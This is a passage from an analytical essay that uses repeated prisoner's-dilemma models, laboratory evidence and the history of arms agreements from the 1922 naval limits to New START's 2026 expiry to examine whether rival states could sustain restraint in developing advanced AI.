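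If its rival plays tit-for-tat, a state can cheat once and then return to care. It gains 2 this year and loses 3 next year, when it is careful and its rival retaliates, so cheating is not worthwhile if δ is at least two thirds. But if δ is above two thirds, the victim would rather not retaliate. If it did, and both sides went on copying each other, they would take turns being hasty and average 2.5 a year each, whereas overlooking the breach would bring both back to 3. A state that understands this may doubt that its rival would retaliate.

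Mistakes are a more serious problem, since intelligence services misread rivals. Suppose each state has a 5 percent chance each year of mistaking a careful rival for a hasty one. If both play grim trigger, the chance that their restraint lasts ten years is 36 percent. Under tit-for-tat, a single error starts a cycle of alternating retaliation, and a further error may end the cycle or turn it into mutual haste. If each state is equally likely to mistake a hasty rival for a careful one, each side's long-run average payoff is 2.25, the same as if both chose between care and haste by tossing a coin every year.

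A state can limit the damage by sometimes overlooking an apparent breach. If it does so with probability q, a rival who cheats once gains 2 but expects to lose only 3(1 − q) the next year. At δ = 0.9, cheating remains unprofitable as long as q is below about 0.26. If two states each overlook one apparent breach in four, a false alarm leads to three rounds of retaliation on average, provided no further errors occur. Better intelligence would reduce the number of false alarms.

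### Laboratory evidence

Theory allows both restraint and permanent conflict, so experiments can help show which one people choose. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó (2005) had 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, play prisoner's dilemmas anonymously for money. In half the sessions, a die roll after each round decided whether a pair would play again, with a 0, 1/2 or 3/4 probability of continuing. In the other half, pairs knew they would play exactly one, two or four rounds, the average lengths of the random games. No two students met in more than one game.

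This design separates the effect of an open future from the effect of a long game. The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices from the fourth game onwards, when the students had some experience:

| Rule for ending the game | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 chance of continuing | 46 | 41 | 39 | 35 |
| Exactly four rounds | 35 | 22 | 19 | 11 |
| 1/2 chance of continuing | 31 | 26 | 20 | 13 |
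| Exactly two rounds | 13 | 7 | – | – |

Students cooperated 9 or 10 percent of the time in one-shot games, about as often as in the last round of four-round games. They cooperated more from the first round when the end was open than when the number of rounds was fixed, even though the expected length was the same. Backward induction predicts no cooperation in the fixed-length games, but a third of the students still began the four-round games by cooperating.

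Dal Bó also tested the threshold with two sets of payoffs. Grim trigger requires δ to be at least 0.54 when T = 100, R = 65 and P = 35, but only 0.45 when R = 75 and P = 45. When the chance of continuing was one half, which lies between the two thresholds, both players cooperated in 3 percent of rounds under the first set of payoffs and 19 percent under the second. That is a large difference for a small change in payoffs, although mutual cooperation was still uncommon.

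Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from 15 papers, with 2,415 participants and about 157,000 choices. By their seventh repeated game, 49 percent of participants cooperated in the first round if mutual cooperation could be an equilibrium, compared with 14 percent if it could not. *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2011) also found that where cooperation could not be an equilibrium, it fell to low levels as participants gained experience, playing between 23 and 77 repeated games.

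The cost of being exploited explains part of the gap. Dal Bó and Fréchette consider a player who thinks the opponent is equally likely to play grim trigger or to defect every time. For that player, grim trigger is the better choice only if

δ ≥ (g + ℓ)/(1 + g + ℓ), where g = (T − R)/(R − P) and ℓ = (P − S)/(R − P).

In the running example, g is 1 and ℓ is 0.5, so the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.6. If being the only careful state were much worse, with S at −6 instead of 0, the threshold would rise to about 0.82. Jervis was therefore right to consider the harm of being exploited. In experiments with a 7/8 chance of continuing, 86 percent of participants cooperated when ℓ was one third, but only about a third did when ℓ was 3.5 and g was slightly higher. These results are discouraging because states that fear falling behind in AI believe that S is very low.

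A higher chance of continuing increases cooperation more among experienced players. From the pooled data, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that raising this chance from about 10 to 90 percent increases cooperation by about 13 percentage points in a participant's first repeated game and by 61 in the fifteenth. Governments have not had this kind of practice with AI rivalries, so the first-game estimate may be more relevant to them. However, they can talk to each other and study past rivalries, which Dal Bó's students could not.

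In all these experiments, the payoffs stayed the same from round to round and no player could eliminate another. The results are good evidence that people respond to the possibility of future retaliation, but not of how they behave when one move could make retaliation impossible.

### What states need in order to reciprocate

International relations scholars used the theory of repeated games to explain how states could cooperate even though no world government enforces their agreements. Fearon gives the example of spy satellites. Each superpower could leave the other's satellites alone, knowing that if it attacked them, it would lose its own.

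Restraint of this kind does not always need a treaty. *Arms Races and Cooperation* (Downs, Rocke and Siverson, 1985) compared three ways of slowing an arms race: unilateral action, negotiation and tacit bargaining. *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control* defines tacit bargaining as a state's attempt to influence another's policy through its actions rather than through diplomatic exchanges. For instance, the United States might delay fielding an autonomous weapon and watch whether China does the same. In a 1990 book, Downs and Rocke modelled arms races as a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

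Repeated play can sustain restraint only if a state remains the same player from one round to the next. A new government must expect to benefit from its predecessor's restraint and to suffer for its predecessor's breaches. It must also control the people who act in its name. Downs and colleagues list problems of control among the uncertainties that complicate arms races. Private companies do much of the work on AI, and if a laboratory breaks its government's promise, the rival has to decide whether the government cheated or could not control the laboratory.

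States also need to see what their rivals do. Oye argues that reciprocity requires states to tell cooperation from defection and respond in kind. Early Cold War arms control often failed on this point. The Soviet Union refused on-site inspections because it did not trust American inspectors not to spy, and Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that you cannot stop a mouse from going for the cheese. The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty avoided the problem because each side could easily detect atmospheric tests from outside the other's territory and resume its own if the other cheated. AI development is only partly visible from outside. A satellite can photograph a large data centre, but it cannot show whether engineers spent six months testing a model.

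Punishment must also be credible and severe enough to deter cheating. A threat to start a nuclear war over a skipped safety test would hardly be credible, and a protest note would hardly hurt. Resuming a suspended weapons programme comes closer to meeting both conditions, because it hurts the cheat and protects the state that resumes it. Fearon points to civil wars as a case where tit-for-tat may not apply, because a faction that seizes power can eliminate its opponents or permanently weaken them, leaving them unable to punish it later. A decisive strategic advantage in AI would create the same problem between states.

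Finally, both states must care enough about later rounds. Oye suggests that governments can sometimes make later rounds matter more by spreading an exchange over time. If two states each stop one training run a month and check each other's compliance before the next step, they have less to gain from any single breach than if they stopped everything at once. He also argues that cooperation becomes harder as the number of players grows. A contest between two powers is therefore a favourable case, though less so if third countries can build the same systems.

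### Why a long future can delay a deal

The repeated prisoner's dilemma leaves out how states choose the terms of their restraint. Many terms are usually possible, and the two sides will disagree about which are best. The United States might want a limit on new data centres that preserved its lead, while China might want one that let it catch up. Fearon therefore adds a bargaining stage, in which two states must agree on one of two deals before they can start to cooperate. Each state prefers a different deal and can hold out in the hope that the other gives way first.

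A long future makes either deal easier to enforce, for the reasons already given. But it also raises the value of getting the better deal, because the winner enjoys its terms for longer, and a patient state loses little by reaching the same deal a year later. Suppose that, compared with no deal, the better deal is worth 6 a year to a state and the worse one 5. If neither state gives way at the outset, the expected delay in Fearon's model is one year when states discount the future at 10 percent a year, two years at 5 percent, and ten years at 1 percent.

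Fearon applies this to the arms race of the 1950s. Matthew Evangelista, a historian of the period's arms talks, had concluded that American officials preferred an open arms race to any agreement they could realistically get, which would make the arms race a case of Deadlock. Fearon thinks they were holding out for better terms. In June 1955 John Foster Dulles, the Secretary of State, wrote that the Soviet economy "cannot indefinitely sustain the effort to match our military output." Dulles considered the race costly but expected the Soviet Union to give way first. Once satellites had made verification easier, the main obstacles to the SALT I agreement of 1972 were disagreements over which missiles to count and how many each side could keep.

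The evidence is suggestive at best, and Fearon calls his assessment preliminary. The mathematical result also depends on how the states bargain. If each can propose any compromise and knows exactly what the other wants, they typically agree at once. If each is unsure what the other would accept, long delays are possible but not certain. The argument that patience helps enforcement is better supported than the argument that it hinders negotiation.

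Even so, states cannot always avoid a dispute by accepting whatever terms are on offer, because unequal terms are harder to enforce. In the running example, a deal that gives each side 3 a year requires a δ of at least 0.5 from both. If the deal gives one state 4 and the other 2, the disadvantaged state keeps to it only if its δ is at least 0.75. Shorter agreements may ease the bargaining problem. In Fearon's model, states settle sooner when the benefits of cooperation last only a fixed time, so a two-year agreement on safety testing would give them less reason to hold out than a permanent limit on computing power. But the shorter agreement's known end date could bring back the last-round problem, unless both sides expected to renew it.

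## Reputation and the record of arms agreements

A state's trust in its rival to keep or renew an agreement depends partly on what the rival has done before. A breach can prompt reciprocity, in which the injured state responds, for instance by resuming a weapons programme it had stopped. It can also change the rival's reputation, meaning what anyone, including governments the breach did not harm, expects the rival to do next.

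Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, separate reciprocity from reputation because scholars often credit reputation with cooperation that may come from fear of retaliation. If a state keeps a promise about AI to protect its reputation, publicising every breach will strengthen the promise, because a cheat would lose the trust of partners around the world. Publicity adds little if the state keeps its promise because it fears retaliation, which requires the injured rival to be able to see a breach and answer it.

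Sanctions against a state that breaks an agreement may reflect either a loss of reputation or an attempt to coerce it. Downs and Jones suggest telling the two apart by where cooperation is reduced. A government that has come to distrust the violator reduces cooperation where another breach would hurt its own interests most, while a government that wants to coerce the violator reduces it where this hurts the violator most. By that test, they treat the sanctions on Iraq for violating its weapons inspection agreement as coercion rather than a loss of reputation.

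### How a reputation forms

A state can have a reputation only if others are unsure about it. Game theorists use the word "type" for the facts about a player that the others cannot see, such as how much it values keeping its word. Suppose A thinks that B is equally likely to be reliable, and keep an agreement in 95 percent of years, or opportunistic, and keep it in 60 percent. After one year of compliance, the probability that B is reliable rises from 50 percent to

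(0.5 × 0.95)/(0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 61 percent.

After five years it is 91 percent. A breach in the sixth year would lower it to 55 percent, undoing more than four years of compliance.

But an opportunist can behave well for a while to gain trust. Downs and Jones describe a model by the economist Joel Sobel in which the gain from cheating varies between rounds. A player builds a good reputation while the stakes are low and exploits it when they are high. This is a problem for any plan to build trust between Washington and Beijing by starting with minor agreements on AI. If a reliable state and an opportunist would both keep a minor agreement in 95 percent of years, even twenty years of compliance would give the other side no evidence of which one it was dealing with.

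Governments also want a reputation for resolve, which political scientists usually define as willingness to risk war for one's aims. This can conflict with a reputation for restraint. If China fields a new autonomous weapon and the United States keeps its own in testing for another six months, some observers will see patience and others fear of confrontation. A state that retaliates for an ambiguous breach looks resolute, but may also look as if it wanted an excuse. In principle, a state can earn both reputations by showing restraint while its rival does and responding firmly when its rival does not. That works only if observers agree on who broke the agreement first, and much of the evidence about military AI is secret.

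### Whether states learn from each other's past behaviour

Most of the debate over state reputation concerns resolve. In *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), Jonathan Mercer applied findings from psychology to crises among the European powers before the First World War. People tend to attribute behaviour they dislike to character and behaviour they welcome to circumstances. A government is pleased when its adversary backs down, so it attributes the retreat to circumstances. Mercer concluded that a state can get a reputation for toughness among its adversaries but not one for weakness.

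Daryl Press was more sceptical in *Calculating Credibility* (2005). He studied how leaders assessed their opponents during crises, including how German leaders assessed Britain and France in the 1930s and how American leaders assessed the Soviet Union during the Cold War. He found no sign that they predicted an opponent's behaviour from its record of backing down. They looked at its military power and at how much it cared about the issue. Khrushchev let deadlines over Berlin pass without acting, yet American officials took Soviet threats more seriously as Soviet forces grew.

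Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo replied in 2015 that the critics had looked for the effects of reputation during crises, but that reputation should have its effect before a crisis starts. It changes estimates of how much a state cares about an issue. By the time leaders meet in a crisis, they have already absorbed the old evidence, so they discuss what is new. Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, for example, its foreign minister inferred from Britain's conduct over Suez and Rhodesia that Britain would not fight. A study of the crisis after the invasion would miss that inference.

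Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo used data on 2,332 militarised incidents between 1816 and 2001 to see which countries faced new challenges. They controlled for power, distance, alliances, democracy and how many disputes a country had recently been in. A country that had yielded without fighting in the previous year was more than twice as likely to face a challenge as one that had not yielded for ten years. When they left out challenges by the state the country had yielded to, the increase in risk fell from over 100 percent to about 60 percent, which suggests that states outside the original dispute also draw lessons from it.

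The effect also depended on the issue. A country that had just yielded over territory was more than fifteen times as likely to face a new territorial challenge. Yielding over another issue had a much smaller and statistically insignificant effect on territorial challenges.

These numbers are good evidence that challenges tend to follow retreats, but weaker evidence that retreats cause them. A country may retreat because it is declining in ways the usual measures of power don't capture, and that decline would also invite the next challenge. A sceptic replying to the two in War on the Rocks, an online security magazine, accepts that a country's record probably influences its adversaries, but denies that the United States must intervene in one country to coerce another effectively.

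Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo count a state as having yielded if it backed down in a militarised dispute. A state that delays an AI model because its rival has agreed to do the same has not backed down under threat, so this research gives only indirect support to leaders who fear that restraint for the sake of safety will look weak.

Evidence about keeping promises is more relevant, and it comes mostly from alliances. In an article for War on the Rocks, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo cite research showing that states that honour their alliances attract more partners and get better terms. LeVeck and Narang argue in *How International Reputation Matters* (2017) that a past violation is a useful signal only if a reliable ally would have been less likely to commit it.

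### Several reputations, and several leaders

Downs and Jones argue that all but the newest states have many reputations. Governments keep some kinds of agreement much more faithfully than others, and their partners would be foolish to ignore this. On their account, when a state breaks an agreement, others should trust it less only in agreements that are hard to keep for similar reasons and that it values no more than the one it broke.

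Suppose the yearly cost of complying with an agreement is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 10, and a state breaks the agreement whenever the cost exceeds the benefit. Each year, the state has a 10 percent chance of breaking an agreement worth 9 and a 60 percent chance of breaking one worth 4. If the same events drive both costs, a state that breaks the more valuable agreement will also break the other, while a breach of the less valuable one is much weaker evidence about the other. If the costs are unrelated, partners learn nothing about one agreement from a breach of the other.

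By this reasoning, a state's breach of a fisheries treaty would be almost no evidence that it would break a promise to test AI models. Its breach of a promise about another secret technology with both civilian and military uses would be stronger evidence. Downs and Jones also observe that states almost never follow grim trigger, which would require them to punish a breach by refusing forever to make a similar treaty. The burden of compliance fluctuates, and governments know they may want some leniency themselves one day.

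A change of leader may also limit the damage from a breach. McGillivray and Smith (2000), in *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments*, modelled a prisoner's dilemma in which a state refuses to cooperate with a leader who has cheated, but starts afresh with the successor. After each round, citizens can replace their leader at a cost K. They will replace a cheat if

K ≤ (R − P)δ/(1 − δ).

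With the payoffs used earlier (R = 3, P = 1) and δ at 0.9, they would pay up to 18 to restore cooperation. A leader who expects this keeps agreements if

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − R + ψ),

where ψ is the value of one more round in office. With T at 5 and ψ at 6, a δ of 0.25 is enough, compared with 0.5 under ordinary grim trigger. Leaders whom citizens can easily remove are therefore easier to trust. Where removal is very costly, hostility may last as long as the leader does. McGillivray and Smith give the example of Jordan's King Hussein. The Gulf states cut economic ties with Jordan over its stance on Iraq, and quickly offered help when Hussein died in 1999, although his son changed little in Jordan's policy.

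Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found that a change of leader did not restore a country's reputation for resolve. Countries that had retreated faced about as many challenges whether or not the leader responsible was still in power. If the model does apply to agreements, it has mixed implications for the United States and China. American voters can remove a president who breaks a promise, which Chinese citizens cannot do with their leader. But Beijing may wonder whether an American promise will outlast the president who made it. Still, leadership transitions and social unrest can sometimes make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026).

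### Why arms control is rare

A state with a poor reputation could still reach an agreement by letting its rival watch it closely. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, set out to explain why this seldom happens. In their model, state B can secretly try to build new weapons. An attempt costs k and succeeds within one period with probability λ. If it fails, state A notices it with probability τ. An agreement saves the two sides a total of S by avoiding an arms race or a war, and A can use this saving to reward B for holding back. B can be persuaded to comply if

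δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k,

where G is how much better off B would be with the weapons than if A caught and punished it. The left side is the largest reward B could lose, multiplied by the chance that its cheating comes to light. The right side is what B expects to gain by cheating.

With δ = 0.9, S = 20, G = 50 and k = 1, A must be able to detect at least 31 percent of failed attempts if an attempt has a 20 percent chance of success in one period. If the chance of success is 30 percent, A must be able to detect at least 56 percent. If the chance of success is above about 42 percent, even certain detection is not enough, because B would too often have its weapons before A could react.

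Coe and Vaynman assume that periods are short, so that λ is small, and prove that some level of monitoring always makes an agreement possible, even over a decisive new weapon, provided that the monitoring does not weaken B. The assumption of short periods would fail for AI if a state could build a decisive system before its rival could detect the work.

One explanation for the rarity of arms control is that monitoring usually weakens the state that accepts it. An inspector who checks a base for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. The monitored state must be open enough for its rival to detect cheating, but not so open that the rival would do better to exploit what it has learned. When no level of openness meets both requirements, there is no agreement. The problem is worst for weapons that are small, quick to make or similar to civilian products, and for sites that contain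 other secrets.

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 and would have benefited from proving it. But the United States was trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him, and the Central Intelligence Agency had placed agents in inspection teams. The office that hid Iraq's weapons work also ran Saddam's personal security, so inspecting it would have revealed how to kill him. Iraq obstructed the inspectors, and American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

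In the negotiations that led to the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States first proposed inspections of almost any missile site at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. It later proposed access to a single production plant, with a sensor to detect whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. This arrangement would have missed some cheating, but both governments considered it good enough.

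Coe and Vaynman show convincingly that officials worried about what inspectors would see. It is harder to show that this worry, rather than a dispute over terms of the kind Fearon describes, prevented a given agreement. Still, their argument is useful for predicting which limits on AI would be easier to agree on. They expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons, because ships are large and look nothing like civilian goods. A limit on giant data centres would resemble a limit on warships, but an inspector checking how long developers had tested a model might steal it or learn how to defeat it.

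### Warships, 1922 to 1936

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited capital ships, the largest warships, to a total of 525,000 tons each for Britain and the United States and 315,000 tons for Japan, with smaller limits for France and Italy. No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, and the five powers largely stopped building capital ships for ten years. A treaty signed in London in 1930 extended the pause to 1936 and added limits on smaller warships for Britain, the United States and Japan.

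There were no inspections. Coe and Vaynman explain that spies and newspapers were enough, because a battleship took years to build, usually in plain view. The same governments also discussed limits on aircraft and armies but agreed on none. Civilian factories could quickly switch to making bombers, so such limits would have needed inspectors, whom Britain refused to accept. Its naval staff feared that inspectors would discover how low Britain's stocks of war material had fallen. France would then have had reason to doubt Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

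States cheated on a small scale. Italy and Japan built cruisers that exceeded the 10,000-ton limit by a thousand tons or more, and nobody retaliated. British officials had expected to fail to detect such small excesses and did not consider them important. The limits ended after Japan, whose navy resented its lower quota, gave the required two years' notice in December 1934. The other powers could anticipate this. The United States had already begun to build up to its treaty limits, and it later allowed itself larger guns and ships.

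Reciprocity sustained the Washington naval limits for more than a decade, partly because any large breach would have been discovered years before it mattered. It could not keep Japan in the treaty once Japanese leaders valued freedom of action more than American restraint, even though the United States could outbuild them. Reputation played a smaller part than one might expect. When Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, it broke another treaty from the same conference, on the integrity of China. Britain and the United States kept to the naval limits anyway, which fits Downs and Jones's view that a breach in one area does limited damage to a state's reputation in others.

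### Missiles and missile defences

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced two agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union in May 1972. The Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which had no end date, allowed each side only two sites for defence against such missiles, with 100 interceptors at each. The two governments cut this to one site in 1974. Both agreements relied on satellites and other national means of observation, which each side promised not to interfere with. Similar talks had failed in 1964, and Coe and Vaynman attribute the later success to better satellites.

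The Interim Agreement did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry, and both sides added thousands. When it expired in 1977, they announced that they would keep observing it while they negotiated a successor. The end date did not bring an immediate rush to exceed the limits, probably because neither side believed their dealings were over.

The clearest breach of the ABM Treaty was a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's borders, facing outward, because an inland one could help guide a national defence. American satellites found the Krasnoyarsk radar in 1983. Soviet officials said for years that it was for tracking objects in space, but in 1989 they admitted that it broke the treaty and agreed to dismantle it. The United States publicly accused the Soviet Union of the breach and eventually made the radar's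 removal a condition for a new treaty on strategic weapons, but did not respond by building a banned defence of its own.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that the US government is typically reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. The Krasnoyarsk case, which took six years to settle, partly supports this argument. But the radar there was unfinished and had no network of interceptors, so it did not threaten the American deterrent, and the United States had time for a slow and limited response.

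The United States ended the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by legally withdrawing from it. President George W. Bush gave six months' notice in December 2001, citing the need to defend against states such as North Korea. Russia responded the day after the withdrawal took effect by abandoning START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. Its larger response came in 2018, when Vladimir Putin presented several new nuclear delivery systems and described them as an answer to American missile defences.

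### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its members may not develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins for use as weapons. The convention did not create an inspection body. A state that suspected another of breaking the treaty could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union helped launch the Biological Weapons Convention, then greatly expanded its secret biological weapons programme. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and much of it was run inside a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States voiced its suspicions in 1980 but could not prove them. Western governments learned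 the scale of the programme only when Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain in 1989. Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

Reciprocity could hardly have deterred the Soviet programme. In the repeated game described earlier, with δ at 0.9, cheating is advantageous if the other side takes more than six years to respond, and here the delay was about fifteen years. American restraint did not depend on reciprocity either. President Richard Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty, partly because American nuclear weapons made them unnecessary, and the United States did not restart its programme when it learned of the Soviet one. Some Soviet scientists later recalled assuming that the Americans were cheating too, so American restraint earned little trust when nobody could check it.

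After Pasechnik's defection, American and British leaders privately pressed Mikhail Gorbachev, and experts from the three countries visited some of each other's laboratories. The United States nevertheless signed the START I treaty on strategic nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union in 1991. This is strong evidence against the idea that one serious breach ruins a state's reputation everywhere. But START I included detailed inspections, so it required much less trust than the convention had.

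An attempt to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention failed in 2001. The American government objected that the proposed system would miss cheating while exposing commercial secrets and biological defence work, which is the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe. Their theory predicts no agreement in such circumstances. The convention exists despite that prediction, but for almost two decades it failed to restrain the Soviet Union, the member that most wanted the weapons.

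### New START and its end

The New START treaty between the United States and Russia took effect in February 2011. NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms* lists the limits for each side as 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads, 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total. To verify compliance, the two sides used satellites and exchanged data, and each could carry out up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed.

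In February 2023, Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START without withdrawing from the treaty. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can't Give Up on Arms Control Now* says he was trying to use the treaty as leverage against American aid to Ukraine, and that Russia continued to respect the numerical limits. The United States responded by withholding most of the data the treaty required, but it also kept to the limits. For three years, each side withheld information without starting an open build-up, a more measured form of reciprocity than grim trigger.

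New START could not be extended again and expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025, Putin had offered to respect its limits for another year if the United States did the same. Experts who spoke to The Moscow Times (2026) thought the offer should be easy to accept. President Donald Trump initially called it a good idea, but in January he told an interviewer, "If it expires, it expires. We'll just do a better agreement" (Arms Control Association, *Trump on New START*, 2026). He wanted a new treaty that might also include China.

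One explanation is the bargaining Fearon describes, in which a state gives up a deal now in the hope of better terms later. The American government gave other reasons. In an essay reported by RFE/RL, Secretary of State Marco Rubio appealed to reputation, arguing that Russia had made the treaty unworkable through repeated violations and the suspension. But his main concern was China, whose stockpile had grown from just over 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600. Even a perfectly reliable Russia would not have solved that problem, so the episode is weak evidence about how much Russia's record mattered.

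The immediate aftermath was calmer than one would expect from a simple last-round argument. Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) reports that Sergei Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, promised on 11 February to keep Russian forces steady for now if the United States did the same. Thomas DiNanno, a senior American arms control official, indicated that American forces would expand only on the president's orders. Another official, Christopher Yeaw, knew of no informal agreement. These statements offered a basis for tacit restraint but no reliable way to check it, since satellites can count missile silos but not the warheads inside a missile.

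Talks made little progress over the following months. In August, a source told Kommersant that Russia and the United States had no dialogue on arms control and that Russia saw no point in offering new initiatives (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). By late September, the Kremlin was complaining about the delay and warning that negotiations would take a long time (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

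Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) reports that they committed to upholding "strategic stability", meaning that no side has reason to strike first. They also promised dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. An analyst quoted in Cole's *Winners and Losers From Trump, Xi and Putin's Summit* (2026) said that China avoided committing to three-way nuclear negotiations. China has long insisted that the United States and Russia first cut their much larger arsenals.

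### Missile defence and the fear of a final advantage

These cases suggest that rivals who distrust each other can still hold back when breaches are visible and slow to bring an advantage, and the other side can respond. They cannot show whether restraint would survive if both sides expected the next breakthrough to end their rivalry, because there was no case in which both sides expected that. A few extra battleships would not have conquered Japan or the United States. Soviet germ weapons did not remove the American nuclear deterrent, and New START left the United States and Russia each able to destroy the other.

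Missile defence comes closest to making an arms race winner-take-all. A country that could stop nearly every incoming missile could threaten nuclear war without fearing retaliation. Even a partial defence might be enough if the country first launched a surprise attack on the other side's forces, because the defence would then have to stop only the missiles that survived.

By 1972, however, neither government expected to build such a defence soon. An attacker could add warheads and decoys more cheaply than a defender could add interceptors. The United States also had ordinary strategic reasons to sign. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the Nixon administration pursued disarmament, stability and American advantage together in the ABM negotiations. The treaty shows that rivals can give up a race when the prize looks out of reach, which is easier than giving up one they expect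 to win.

Expectations changed in March 1983, when President Ronald Reagan proposed a defence that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". At a summit in Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev nearly agreed to very deep cuts in their nuclear arsenals. Gorbachev insisted that work on the new defence stay in the laboratory for ten years, Reagan refused, and the talks collapsed. Soviet scientists had advised that their country could defeat the American system far more cheaply than the United States could build it. A few months after the summit, Gorbachev dropped his condition for a deal on intermediate-range missiles, and the two leaders signed the INF Treaty in December 1987.

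The sequence fits the idea that restraint becomes harder when leaders believe in a decisive weapon and easier when they see an answer to it. But it is one episode, and other things were changing at the same time, including the Soviet economy and Gorbachev's view of the West. Many American officials also doubted that Reagan's system would work, so even here the two governments did not share an expectation of final victory. For AI, the comparison depends on whether a state that fell behind would have an answer as cheap as the extra warheads and decoys that Soviet planners could rely on and already knew how to build.

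## Repeated choices with an unknown end date

Governments seldom know when a rivalry will end, so the argument that a known last round destroys restraint rarely applies to them directly. Slantchev (2004) explains in *Game Theory* that theorists use infinitely repeated games to model players who are unsure when their interactions will end.

Suppose a rivalry has a probability h of ending after each round, with no payoffs after it ends. The effective discount factor is then the ordinary discount factor, δ, times the chance of continuing, or δ(1 − h). *Evolutionary games on graphs* gives an equivalent formula with an interest rate in place of δ.

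In the running example, grim trigger requires an effective discount factor of at least 0.5. With δ at 0.9, restraint is possible as long as 0.9(1 − h) ≥ 0.5, so h, the chance that the rivalry ends in a given year, can be as high as 0.44. At that rate, a rivalry lasts 2.25 years on average. Patient states can therefore hold back even in a rivalry they expect to be short, provided that neither knows which year will be the last.

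The limit on h is much lower if the gain from cheating is larger or the response is slow. If a lone hasty state got 9 instead of 5, h could not exceed 0.17. With the original payoffs and a three-year detection lag, h could not exceed 0.12, because the rivalry would have to last three years before retaliation could begin.

*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) notes that a game with a random end and a discounted endless game have the same expected payoffs, but their actual outcomes can differ a great deal. At h = 0.44, 44 percent of rivalries would end after one round, and a state that cheated in that round would never face punishment. A government that worries more about the worst case than the average may therefore be less willing to hold back than the formula suggests.

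In the games described so far, no player wins a prize when the game ends. The same is true in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. A race to AGI, however, could end with a winner.

### A prize at the end

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) added such a prize in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for RAND, an American policy research institute. They modelled two states, such as the United States and China, exactly one of which will develop AGI first. Each state chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that gives less attention to reducing risk. These are the careful and hasty choices of the earlier examples.

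Four numbers describe the one-shot version:

- A is the payoff to the state that develops AGI first.
- B is the payoff to the other state, which can still adopt the technology.
- c is the cost of the added danger, which both states bear if either is hasty.
- x is the chance that a careful state will be first when its rival is hasty. It is below one half, and two states that make the same choice have equal chances.

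Take A = 100, B = 20, x = 0.3 and c = 10 as an illustration. Each state's expected payoff is then:

| | Rival is careful | Rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| State is careful | 0.5A + 0.5B = 60 | xA + (1 − x)B − c = 34 |
| State is hasty | (1 − x)A + xB − c = 66 | 0.5A + 0.5B − c = 50 |

Against a careful rival, haste improves a state's chance of being first, which is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), but it also brings the danger c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

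(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

Here the left side is 16 and the right side is 10, so both states are hasty and get 50 instead of 60. If c were above 16, the game would be a trust dilemma.

Haste remains the best reply to haste however large c is, because in Abraham and colleagues' model both states lose c whenever either is hasty, even if the careful one develops AGI first. If the danger came only from a hasty state winning, a careful state could reduce it by winning. Care would then be the best reply to haste once c exceeded about 53.

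### Waiting for AGI

In the repeated version, the states choose again every round until AGI arrives. After each round, the game continues with probability p. Otherwise AGI arrives, the states receive the payoffs in the table, and the game ends. The chance of ending, h in the earlier formula, is therefore 1 − p.

In each round without AGI, the states earn interim returns from ordinary progress in AI. Each gets C if both are careful and D if both are hasty. If only one is hasty, it gets F and the careful state gets E. Suppose C = 5, D = 3, E = 1 and F = 8.

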